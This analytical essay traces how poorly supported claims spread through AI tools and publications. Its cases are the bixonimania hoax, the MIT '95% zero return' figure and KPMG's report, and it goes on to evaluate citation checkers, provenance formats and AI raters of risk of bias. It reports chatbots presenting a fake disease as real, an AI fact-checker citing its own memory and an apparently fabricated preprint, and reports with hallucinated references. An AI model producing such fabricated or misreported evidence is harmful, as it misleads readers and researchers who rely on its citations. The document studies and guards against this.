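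In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published a paper that presented the disease as real. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. They found that patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time and those with mild ones 3.1 hours. Just after discussing screen time, they describe bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cite the second fake paper. The fake disease therefore seemed to explain a real correlation and looked more plausible because of it.

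Nobody has published evidence of how the authors found the paper they cited, so we don't know whether AI played any part in this link. They could have got the reference from a chatbot, or found the paper with an ordinary search and not read it. The newsletter aicentral, in *Bixonimania*, reports that Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who let AI tools compile their references, and that may be what happened here.

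*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, one of them to a fictitious disease, and says that the authors disagree with the decision. It doesn't name the other two references or mention AI.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* article made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. If so, the claim passed from AI tools into the literature and back. This would fit Schuster and colleagues' finding that models favor authoritative publishers. But nobody seems to have asked the same chatbots the same questions before and after the article appeared in November 2024. The answers quoted from April 2024 can't show its effect because they came seven months earlier.

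Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* bixonimania was probably made up, then a few days later described it as real. OpenAI replied that the early tests predate its current models, which it called "better at providing safe, accurate medical information". That is a reasonable explanation for the 2024 results, but not for the March 2026 contradiction. Repeating the test now wouldn't settle the matter, because a chatbot that searches for bixonimania will find dozens of articles about the hoax.

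### Errors in the story of the hoax

Writers who warned about bixonimania made errors of their own. The headline on Nurse.org says that ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but nothing in the article supports that number. The newsletter aicentral describes a viral thread that raised it to 40 million, apparently by borrowing OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day. aicentral also says that the *Cureus* article stayed up for nearly two years and that the journal's peer reviewers cited the fake paper. The article was actually up for 16 months, and its authors cited the paper, not the reviewers.

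People could have made all of these mistakes without AI. AI's role is clearer in the case of Lenz, a fact-checking service in which AI models gather sources and debate a claim. Lenz rated as "Mostly True" the claim that researchers had invented bixonimania using AI-written preprints and had found that AI systems then treated it as real, with 12 sources in support and none against.

According to Lenz's own summaries, only three of those 12 mention bixonimania. One is a social media post, and another is labelled "LLM Background Knowledge", which means the model cited its own memory. At least three of the other nine date from before March 2024, and nobody had published the name by then.

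The verdict depends mostly on the third source that mentions the disease, a preprint dated August 2024. According to Lenz's summary, the researchers wrote the fake papers with OpenAI's GPT-4o and posted them on arXiv and medRxiv. The papers actually appeared on Preprints.org, and OpenAI released GPT-4o a week after the second one went online. Either the August preprint exists and its account of the hoax is wrong, or the AI fact-checker used a fabricated reference to confirm the story of the hoax.

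Lenz was right on the main point, that the hoax happened. Two of its three AI reviewers flagged the lack of independent confirmation and rated the claim "Misleading". But the overall verdict and the 12-to-0 count appear at the top of the page, and hurried readers may not read further.

### The claim that 95% of organisations get no return from AI

In the summer of 2025, the NANDA group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *The GenAI Divide*, a report on how companies were using generative AI. Its summary states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on an investment of $30–40 billion. The 95% figure became one of the most repeated statistics about AI in business.

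Fortune (2025) covered the report on 18 August, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, covered it the same week. A later online essay, *The $40 Billion Infrastructure Gap*, used the figure to argue that companies need better AI governance. The table shows how the figure's meaning changed.

| Document | What the percentage counts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA, summary | 95% of organisations fail | Any return |
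| MIT NANDA, main text | 5% of custom AI tools for businesses succeed | A "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit |
| Fortune | About 5% of pilot programmes succeed | Rapid growth in revenue |
| Law Gazette | 95% of projects fail | Any return |
| *The $40 Billion Infrastructure Gap* | 95% of investments fail, or 19 of every 20 dollars | Any measurable effect on profit |

The first change happened inside the report. Its main text counts a tool as successfully implemented only if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect. A tool that saved a company a little money would fail that test without having produced "zero return". The figure also excludes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, for which the report says about 83% of pilots led to implementation.

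The report says that 60% of organisations evaluated custom or specialised AI tools, 20% ran a pilot and 5% put a tool into production. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore put a tool into production, which contradicts the popular claim that 95% of pilots fail. The 95% of organisations that did not put a tool into production include the 40% that never evaluated one.

Legal scholar Kevin Werbach looked for the evidence behind the headline figure and couldn't find it. His *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025) notes that the research drew on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences, but the MIT report doesn't describe the organisations or give the answers to its question about return on investment. The MIT report calls its figures "directionally accurate". If the 5% refers to the 52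 organisations, it represents two or three of them. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%.

msukhareva, who writes a newsletter called AI Realist, found the method sound but with significant limitations, and pointed out an interest that few retellings mention. NANDA is developing a technical standard for AI agents, and the report recommends agents as the solution to the problem it describes.

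Fortune's first article gives a different sample, of 150 interviews and 350 employees. It is unclear where those numbers came from, but they could help someone trace the claim, because a later page that repeats them probably relied on Fortune, or on someone who had read it, instead of the report.

Checking the report was also harder than it should have been. Werbach requested a copy through a form on the project's website, received nothing, and later found the file attached to someone else's LinkedIn post. Many writers that week may have had only the news coverage.

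The claim came to look more authoritative as people repeated it without its definition. The Law Gazette called the report an academic study and said it had been credited with wiping a trillion dollars off AI stocks. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) also attributes the fall to remarks by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and says the market treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which it wasn't.

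*The $40 Billion Infrastructure Gap* calls the report the most rigorous assessment of business AI to date and says that independent research by the consultancy McKinsey agrees with it. But the McKinsey survey it cites found that 39% of organisations reported some effect of AI on their earnings. The two surveys asked different questions, so this finding doesn't refute the 95% figure, but it doesn't confirm it either.

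Nobody has established that AI played a role in any of these steps. Journalists and consultants were leaving out definitions long before chatbots existed, and the wording of the later documents doesn't show who or what wrote them. The only text in this chain openly labelled as AI-written is the title of Werbach's post, and that title is accurate.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

In October 2025 the consultancy KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies worldwide use AI to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined its 45 references and judged that only five accurately identified a real source. GPTZero sells the software it used to find the errors, but The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* states that the Financial Times verified them. The organisations named in the disputed examples,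 including the bank UBS and Swiss Federal Railways, also rejected the claims about them. KPMG has since withdrawn the report, according to *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies*.

Many of the references had reworded titles or wrong authors, but GPTZero still found a likely source for each. It then checked whether 33 of these sources supported KPMG's claims. GPTZero published its verdicts on the references separately from its verdicts on the claims, but combining them shows that the two are only loosely related.

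| GPTZero's verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with six of the 16 "hallucinated" ones. The numbers are small, and GPTZero sometimes had to guess which page KPMG meant. Still, correcting the titles would have made the report look much better but would have done little to improve its accuracy.

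The worst errors were in the claims. KPMG said that the Austrian electricity company Verbund was using AI agents, but the closest source is a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up. The apparent source for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway is a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. A reference about the Dutch telecoms company KPN mentions human agents, not AI agents.

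AI probably helped write the report, but this hasn't been proven. GPTZero argues that a person wouldn't reword title after title or repeatedly give a company's name as the author. Its detection software also classified several passages as AI-written. Nine references, including four of the five accurate ones, are formatted differently from the rest, so KPMG's staff may have used a second tool for them or corrected them by hand.

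Before the report's withdrawal, three trade publications and a major Czech newspaper repeated some of its claims in their coverage, according to GPTZero, and ChatGPT and Gemini cited it in conversations that GPTZero published. KPMG had released several national versions that differed little apart from the foreword and contact details, so a search tool could also have found the same claims in what looked like separate reports.

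GPTZero identifies only one repeated claim, that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG attributed this to its own research, but the figure was 71% in its survey of chief executives from the same month and 64% in the previous year's survey. The 55% could be an AI tool's mistake or come from another KPMG survey with a different question. So there is good evidence that a faulty and probably AI-assisted report influenced later documents, but GPTZero doesn't show that any of the false case studies did.

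### Planted pages and a missing example

Two tests in early 2026 looked only at the first link in the chain. In January, the search specialist Lily Ray published a post about a made-up Google update, and in February, a BBC journalist published a made-up hot-dog ranking. Each wanted to see how quickly a claim on a single web page could appear in an AI tool's answer. Because the claims were invented, the testers could be confident that any answer repeating one came from the planted page.

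Such tests are easier to pull off than most real deceptions because nobody else had written about these inventions or about bixonimania, so an AI tool that searched for them found nothing to contradict the false page. A false claim about a well-studied drug would have to compete with hundreds of genuine articles. Marketing claims are often closer to the hoaxes, because a vendor may be the only one to have published a number on the subject.

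That makes marketing statistics an obvious place to look for evidence laundering. But there seems to be no well-documented public case of a marketing statistic being traced from a vendor's survey, through a report known to be AI-written, to a later document that cites the report. Acme's chain is an invented example. KPMG's 55% figure comes closest, but its origin and AI's role in it are unclear.

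### How many cases complete the loop

A loop is complete when an AI tool repeats a poorly supported claim, someone publishes a document based on the tool's answer, and a later writer or AI tool relies on that document for the same claim.

| Case | AI tool repeats the claim | Its answer enters a published document | A later document or AI answer relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania | Documented | Unknown | Suspected but not measured |
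| The 95% figure | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| KPMG's report | Likely | Likely | Documented for one figure, which may not have come from AI |
| Planted pages | Documented | No known example | No known example |

None of the four cases has good evidence for all three links. Each link has at least partial support from some case, so the full path is clearly possible, and some claim has probably followed it. Lenz's fact-check, for example, is an AI-written page that anyone could cite, but no later document is known to have cited it.

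These cases can't show how often weak evidence is laundered through AI tools. Osmanovic Thunström and the two testers planted their claims, and GPTZero found KPMG's report with an automated search for documents with bad references. The 95% figure attracted scrutiny because it was famous. If an ordinary statistic from a white paper completed the loop, it would probably go unnoticed, because no hoaxer would recognise it and no journalist would be looking into it. But hoaxes and exposed reports would attract attention even if laundering through AI tools were rare.

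The evidence is weakest for the middle link, where a person takes something from an AI tool and publishes it. The finished document rarely contains any trace of that step. Finding out whether a chatbot suggested the bixonimania paper for the *Cureus* article would require the search history or chat logs of the people who wrote it.

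## Checking citations and recording where claims come from

The bixonimania reference in *Cureus* would have passed a check that the cited work exists, because the fake paper was on a preprint server. It might also have passed an automated check of whether the paper supports the claim, since the paper does describe the disease. To reject the reference, a checker would have had to trace the claim to its origin and find that there were no patients and no data. Software is fairly good at checking whether a work exists, less reliable at judging whether it supports a claim, and worst at tracing a claim to its origin.

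### Checking that a work exists

A reference checker extracts the reference list from a file and splits each entry into title, authors, year, journal and identifier. It then searches databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar for a matching record and compares the fields. If it finds no match, or only a poor one, it flags the entry for a person to look at.

In July 2026 Badalova and Mayr tested five free citation checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, from wrong identifiers to works that nobody could trace.

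| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

In this test, HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help tell the two apart. This may be because it is designed for papers in the format of one family of language-technology conferences. The other four tools were about twice as likely to flag a faulty reference as a sound one.

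A flag is even weaker evidence of a fault when faulty references are rare, as they are in most papers. Suppose 10 references in 1,000 are faulty and RefChecker performs as it did in the test. It would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 500 sound references, so only about one flag in 50 would be right. The absence of a flag would be much more informative, because the 490 or so unflagged references would probably include no faulty ones. These rates are rough, since 26 of the 33 faulty references in the test came from a single document.

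Many false alarms occur because software misreads a PDF or because no database covers the work. Looser matching would reduce them, but Tay warns that it can also link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. The invented reference then passes the check and is counted as a citation of the real paper.

A checker that accepted any Google Scholar entry as proof that a work exists would pass invented works that are listed there only because other papers cite them. Tay notes that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create such entries, and none of the five tools lists Google Scholar among its databases. But RefChecker also has a language model look up suspicious references on the web, and the model could treat a page that cites an invented work as proof that the work exists.

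### What publishers and arXiv now check

Several publishers and conferences now run such checks on submissions. Frontiers told Naddaf and Quill that its own tool finds possible reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts, though not all of the problems are genuine. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's software for all the journals it owns. For ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. The organisers rejected the manuscripts with hallucinated references but wouldn't say how many there were.

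Even the publications that a screening tool ranks as most suspicious need a human check. *Nature*'s news team examined the 100 publications that Grounded AI's tool had ranked as most suspicious and found that 22 had only genuine references. Another 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

When a submission contains a fabricated reference, Springer Nature withdraws it, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the error doesn't affect the conclusions.

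arXiv has chosen a harsher penalty. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a reference to a non-existent paper. In some cases they must then get work through peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept it. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and complaints from readers to find such papers. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson adds that detection tools have a short useful life, because AI changes and users react to arXiv's measures.

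None of these organisations seems to have published a before-and-after comparison, so the effect of the checks is unknown. One could measure it at arXiv, where an estimated 78.8% of submitted fabricated references were reaching the site in 2025. If that share fell, fewer invented works would be getting through, but authors might not be representing real works any more accurately. Authors can also run a checker themselves and correct only what it flags. In KPMG's report, even accurate references did not always lead to sources that supported the claim.

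### Checking that a source supports a claim

To check whether cited sources support a text, software splits the text into separate claims, finds the relevant passage in each source, and uses a language model to test whether the passage entails the claim. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.

The trade blog's sentence about Acme, for example, contains at least three claims: that Acme ran a survey in 2023, that 68% of respondents thought their billing errors might have fallen, and that they credited automation in general. Acme's survey supports the first two but not the third, because it asked only about Acme's product. A checker that judged the whole sentence at once could easily miss the unsupported claim.

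Splitting a text into claims introduces errors of its own. If the software misses a claim at this stage, nobody checks it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) compared claims extracted by Gemini 2.5 Pro with those in two existing collections. The model found 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts, but only 62% of those in a collection written by an older model.

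A language model used to check citations can also reject correct ones. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o sentences from computer-science papers and the works cited in them. The model accepted 16% or 17% of these correct citations, depending on the prompt, when it saw only the cited work's abstract, and 36% or 38% when it saw the full text. It never accepted a wrong citation. Choi and colleagues blame a lack of specialist knowledge, since small differences in terminology were enough to make the model reject a good source.

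CiteGuard's best-known result, an accuracy of 68.1% compared with 69.2% for people, measures how often an AI agent found a missing citation, not how well it judged whether a source supports a claim. Choi and colleagues gave the agent an existing test of 130 excerpts, each with one citation missing. They counted only the paper that the original author had cited as correct, even if the agent found an equally good alternative. The agent reached 68.1% with the model DeepSeek-R1. With Kimi-K2, it scored 59.7% on these excerpts but only 28.3% on 20 from biomedicine.

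### What weak judges do to an audit

An audit's result depends on how often its judge is wrong in each direction. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good citations and 20% of bad ones. If 90% of a tool's citations are really good, the audit will report

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

and the tool's apparent failure rate will be 17% instead of 10%. Auditors who know both of the judge's rates can correct for this:

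true share = (reported share − bad accepted) / (good accepted − bad accepted)

Here that gives (0.83 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 90%. With a judge as strict as GPT-4o was in Choi and colleagues' test, more than 60% of the citations in a flawless set would appear to fail. The audits of AI tools weren't necessarily that far off. GPT-4o mini, the judge in Seo and colleagues' audit, found 61.2% of citations supported, so it can't have been nearly as strict on that task. But an audit's failure rate is hard to interpret unless the auditors also report how the judge did on citations with known answers.

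Those answers usually come from people, who make mistakes too. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on research questions in their own fields. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the field, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. Four out of five of these were real sentences that the researchers had changed to introduce an error, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source.

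The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. If the scoring only separated supported claims from all others, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. Even if the specialists recognised every supported claim, they must have missed about half of the planted errors. So they seem to have been too trusting, whereas GPT-4o was too strict.

The specialists did much better when they had an argument to assess. Huang and colleagues had AI agents check the same claims and submit evidence wherever they disagreed with the current verdict. The specialists then decided which side had the better case. Over four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 90.9%. The improvement came from people and agents together, but the specialists reviewed only disputed verdicts, so a mistake that an agent shared with the existing verdict would survive that round.

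Human error also affects the pre-AI baseline. If auditors of medical journals missed as many errors as these specialists did, the true rate of major quotation errors would be well above 8.0%. The auditors probably missed fewer, because comparing a sentence with one cited article is easier than searching a whole literature.

Huang and colleagues had the specialists search more widely because a cited page can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The consultancy's white paper, for example, fully supports the sentence about billing errors, but a checker who stops after confirming this won't learn about the 50 customers.

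### Recording where a claim came from

A provenance record can preserve the information the white paper left out. The table shows what such a record could have contained for the two footnotes in the second AI-written report, from 2026.

| Field | Footnote to the trade blog | Footnote to the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Automation reduces billing errors at 68% of companies | The same |
| Passage | "In Acme's 2023 survey, 68% of companies said automation may have reduced billing errors." | "Research shows that automation reduces billing errors at 68% of companies." |
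| Document | The blog post and its address | The white paper and page number |
| Date | Published 2023, retrieved 2026 | Published 2025, retrieved 2026 |
| Transformation | Paraphrased; "may have" and the survey removed | Paraphrased; "research shows" became "several sources confirm" |
| Origin | Acme's 2023 survey: 34 of 50 customers | The same survey, by way of the first AI-written report |

An AI tool can fill in most of these fields as it works. Anthropic's web search tool, for example, returns up to 150 characters of the cited page with each citation. The last field is harder to fill in because the white paper doesn't name its source, and someone would have to find the AI-written report behind it. If nobody can, the entry should be "unknown", and readers shouldn't count the white paper as independent evidence.

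A single record is enough for a claim that rests on one passage, but *Traceable Scholarship* (2026), a paper on AI in the humanities, points out that other claims need more. A writer can support the statement that Kant divided people into races in a certain text by citing the edition and page. To argue that this division conflicts with Kant's view of history, the writer needs several passages, an explanation of how they fit together, and any counter-examples.

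Standard formats for such records already exist. W3C, which develops web standards, recommends a general one called PROV. It describes entities such as documents, the activities that used or produced them, and the agents responsible, which can be people, organisations or software. In Acme's case, the white paper is an entity, writing it was an activity, and the consultancy is an agent. According to the documentation for prov, a software library for the format, a record can also state that one entity derives from another, and whether the derived entity is a revision, a quotation or a document based on a primary source.

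A nanopublication is a small unit of publication built around a single claim. The documentation for nanopub, a software library, lists three parts: the assertion, its provenance (how the assertion came about), and who published it and when. The provenance can also name an earlier nanopublication that the assertion derives from. According to Dublin Core, biomedical researchers have adopted the format for structured claims, such as links between genes and diseases. It would be harder to use for a sentence whose meaning depends on a hedge such as "may have".

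Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that PROV and ordinary activity logs are not enough, because they show what an agent did but not whether a source supports a claim. They propose a graph in which sources lead to reasoning steps and reasoning steps lead to claims. Each link has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each supporting link has a strength from 0 to 1. From this graph they define several measures, including:

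- coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to a source
- soundness, the share of citations whose source entails the claim strongly enough
- contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions

These measures would make many faults easier to find, but they could miss laundering. Rasheed and colleagues define a source as having no incoming links, so tracing a claim back always ends at the page the agent retrieved. The blog and the white paper would be two separate sources, with no place to record the survey behind both. If the report had cited only the white paper, its claim about billing errors could score 100% for coverage and soundness. The graph would need links between sources to expose the problem, which PROV allows.

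### How ten citations become one

Suppose a later report gives ten citations for the 68% figure: Acme's survey, the blog, the white paper and seven articles that rely on one of those. To count the origins, a person or program traces each citation back through the sources given for the figure until reaching a document that reports its own data, or a dead end. All ten paths end at Acme's survey, so the ten citations count as one. If one of the articles led to a separate survey of 400 firms, there would be two origins. This count ignores partial overlap between origins, which the effective number of sources takes into account.

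Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the answer cited several pages for its main claim, but the pages all went back to the same evidence. Checking that each page existed and supported the claim would not have revealed this.

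Software can learn to detect this. Zhao, Hao and colleagues built a test of 1,160 answers. A model had to give up to six judgements on each, including whether the sources were independent and whether the answer dealt fairly with conflicts. A small model reached the right overall verdict in 38% of cases before training and 84% afterwards. But most of the test answers were artificial, and the model only had to compare documents it was given, not find an origin that was missing from the search results.

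*SurveyGen-I* (2025) describes a system for writing literature surveys that scans each retrieved passage for citations. A language model decides which citations point to an original contribution, and the system adds the abstracts of those papers to the writing model's source material. An abstract may still leave out the relevant detail.

Software has difficulty telling original evidence from second-hand evidence. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5.1 to sort excerpts from scientific papers, and a doctoral student then checked the results. Of the supporting excerpts labelled as first-hand, only 36.4% contained original data or results. Another 40.0% were arguments, syntheses or interpretations, which can sometimes count as first-hand. Of those labelled as second-hand, 46.8% referred to another source. Even after looking up some of the underlying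 papers by hand, the researchers obtained 74.5% of them. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, it is an open problem to track a claim reliably through long agent runs, in which software may paraphrase, summarise and store it.

### Trials with readers and agents

Kambhamettu and colleagues built their sorted excerpts into an interface that lets a reader open a citation, see whether the passage relies on another paper, and open that paper too. Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, spent ten minutes checking one claim with this interface and ten minutes checking another with a chatbot that had the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which interface they had used gave the claims an average score of 4.00 with the new interface and 2.87 with the chatbot. Twelve of the 15 followed at least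 one citation to the paper behind it, but the study can't show how much that feature contributed. The software was too slow to use in a real search engine.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues got a less encouraging result from 26 researchers at NASA. Their interface, PaperTrail, matched each claim in an AI answer to claims in the source papers, and marked unsupported claims and omissions. The researchers used it to edit AI-written text, and did a similar task with an interface that only linked sentences to their sources. They trusted the AI less with PaperTrail, rating it 3.68 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.22 with ordinary links. But they kept about as much of its text. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the edited text's similarity to the original draft was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the extra detail was tiring to use under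 time pressure. Their measure counts edited words, though, so a small change that corrected a serious error would barely affect it.

If readers won't act on a warning, developers can train the agent to use evidence better. Zhao, Hao and colleagues used their trained model to reward a small agent for doing so, and had a separate model judge its answers to 512 questions. The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19 out of 7. Much of the gain came from a basic improvement, as the number of answers with no valid citation for the main claim fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share whose sources weren't independent fell from 43% to 35%. The search results were fixed in advance, so the agent couldn't look for an independent source when all the pages it had traced back to the same origin.

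### A good record of bad evidence

The main objection to provenance records is that they show where a claim came from, not whether it is sound. A perfect record of the 68% figure would lead to a vendor's opinion survey of its own customers. The record might make matters worse, since a reader who sees six completed fields and a working link may assume somebody has vetted the evidence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier research showing that citations can increase people's trust in AI answers.

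Defenders of these records can reply that readers have to find a study before they can assess it, and that a record makes finding it much faster. A record also stops readers from counting the same study several times, whatever its quality. The PaperTrail trial suggests that detailed provenance can make people more cautious. But PaperTrail showed people gaps in the evidence, so the trial doesn't tell us how they would react to a record that shows no gaps.

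How likely readers are to trust a claim more than they should therefore depends partly on what the record shows. An origin field with only "Acme survey, 2023" looks like a credential, while "34 of 50 customers who replied to a survey by the vendor" lets readers see that the evidence is weak without opening the link.

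## Grading the strength of evidence

A reader who knows that Acme's 68% comes from 34 of 50 customers still doesn't know how much to trust those answers. Medical researchers have the same problem with studies of treatments, and many use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, they look at all the studies that measured it and rate how certain they are of the treatment's effect.

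### How GRADE works

Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, explain a simplified version with four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Observational studies start at low, because people who get a treatment may differ from people who don't in ways that statistics can't fully correct. Raters then lower the level for any of five reasons:

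- risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting patients know which treatment they were getting
- imprecision: too little data to tell whether the effect is real or large enough to matter
- inconsistency: results that differ between studies for no clear reason
- indirectness: studies of different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the claim
- publication bias: signs that unfavourable results remain unpublished

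Raters can also raise the level of well-run observational studies. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for doing so: a large effect, and bigger effects at higher doses. The full version of GRADE adds a third, which applies when the likely biases would have hidden the effect, as when patients who took a drug did better even though they were sicker to begin with.

The report in the earlier example said that a migraine drug halved the number of attacks, based on one trial with 120 patients. Suppose the trial has the features in this table.

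| Step | What the rater finds | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | A randomised trial | High |
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they were getting and counted their own attacks | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | No other trial to compare it with | Moderate |
| Indirectness | The patients resemble those in the claim | Moderate |
| Imprecision | A very large effect, but only 120 patients | Low |
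| Publication bias | No sign of missing trials | Low |

The level determines how firmly a writer may state the finding. *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization*, a systematic review, lists the standard wording. For the migraine drug, that wording would give these sentences.

| Certainty | Permitted sentence |
|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces the number of attacks. |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces the number of attacks. |
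| Low | The drug may reduce the number of attacks. |
| Very low | It is uncertain whether the drug reduces the number of attacks. |

The report should therefore say that the drug "may reduce" attacks, however many articles it cites. In this scheme, "may reduce" indicates low certainty and "reduces" indicates high certainty, so a model that drops "may" raises the claim's rating without any new evidence.

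### What citation checks miss

An accurate sentence about Acme's survey would pass every citation check, but a manager could still take it as a good reason to buy the software.

Grading would show how weak that reason is. Acme surveyed only its own customers, so there is no comparison group. According to Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, raters start such studies at a low rating and almost always lower it to very low. Acme also collected opinions instead of counting errors, and it has an interest in the answer. A careful writer could say only that it is uncertain whether the software reduces billing errors, and the evidence about automation in general is even weaker.

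*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites an estimate that assessing a study takes 30 to 60 minutes. In Rao and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's deep research agent gave an average of 41 links per question. If each link led to a different study, a person would need about 20 to 41 hours to assess the studies for one question. Grading the sources of AI-written reports on a large scale would therefore require AI to do most of the work.

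### How well AI tools judge risk of bias

Most tests of AI graders cover only risk of bias. The usual tools come from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. Reviewers using the older one, RoB 1, directly rate several possible sources of bias in a trial. With RoB 2, they answer 22 questions in five areas, and fixed rules turn the answers into suggested ratings.

Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, reviewed 19 studies that compared AI tools with people.

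| Task | Range of error rates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Searching: relevant studies missed | 68–96% | 91% |
| Screening: relevant studies wrongly excluded | 1–83% | 28% |
| Extracting data | 4–31% | 14% |
| Rating risk of bias | 10–56% | 27% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the studies tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Bobrovitz et al., 2025) reports that a newer system, otto-SR, kept 96.7% of the relevant studies during screening, compared with 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. It also extracted data more accurately (93.1% compared with 79.7%). But screening and extraction mostly involve finding information, whereas rating bias requires judging what it means.

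Four later studies measured how often a model's ratings of bias in trials matched human ratings. The last column shows how often a rater would have matched them by giving every trial the most common human rating.

| Model | Ratings compared | Matched people | Always the commonest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 75 trials, three levels | 51% | 71% ("high") |
| ChatGPT-o3 | 50 trials, three levels | 46% | 48% ("some concerns") |
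| o3-mini-high | Five areas in each of 29 trials, two levels | 75% | 79% ("low") |
| TRoB-1 | 161 ratings from 24 trials, three levels | 73–74% | 68% ("low") |

The results come from *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025), *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026), *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026), and *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

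Three of the four models did worse than a rater who answered "high" for every trial without looking at it. A figure such as "75% accurate" is therefore hard to interpret without that baseline. The models could still be useful, because a rater who always answers "high" can't tell a good trial from a bad one. ChatGPT-4o could do so to some extent, since it never gave a high-risk rating to a trial that people had rated as low-risk.

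Researchers often use a statistic called kappa to correct for chance agreement. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.22 and ChatGPT-o3 0.23 against Gandhi and colleagues' panel. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* reports scores between 0.27 and 0.39 for four models using RoB 1, but only 0.06 to 0.13 for the same models using RoB 2.

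The models also err in different directions. ChatGPT-4o was lenient, giving a low-risk rating to 12 of the 53 trials that people had rated as high-risk, although it had seen only the trials' methods sections. ChatGPT-o3 was strict, rating 34% of trials as high-risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% in the original reviews. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes four older models that were also too strict and often answered "No Information" when the information was there. Users therefore can't correct for bias across AI models by shifting every rating in the same direction.

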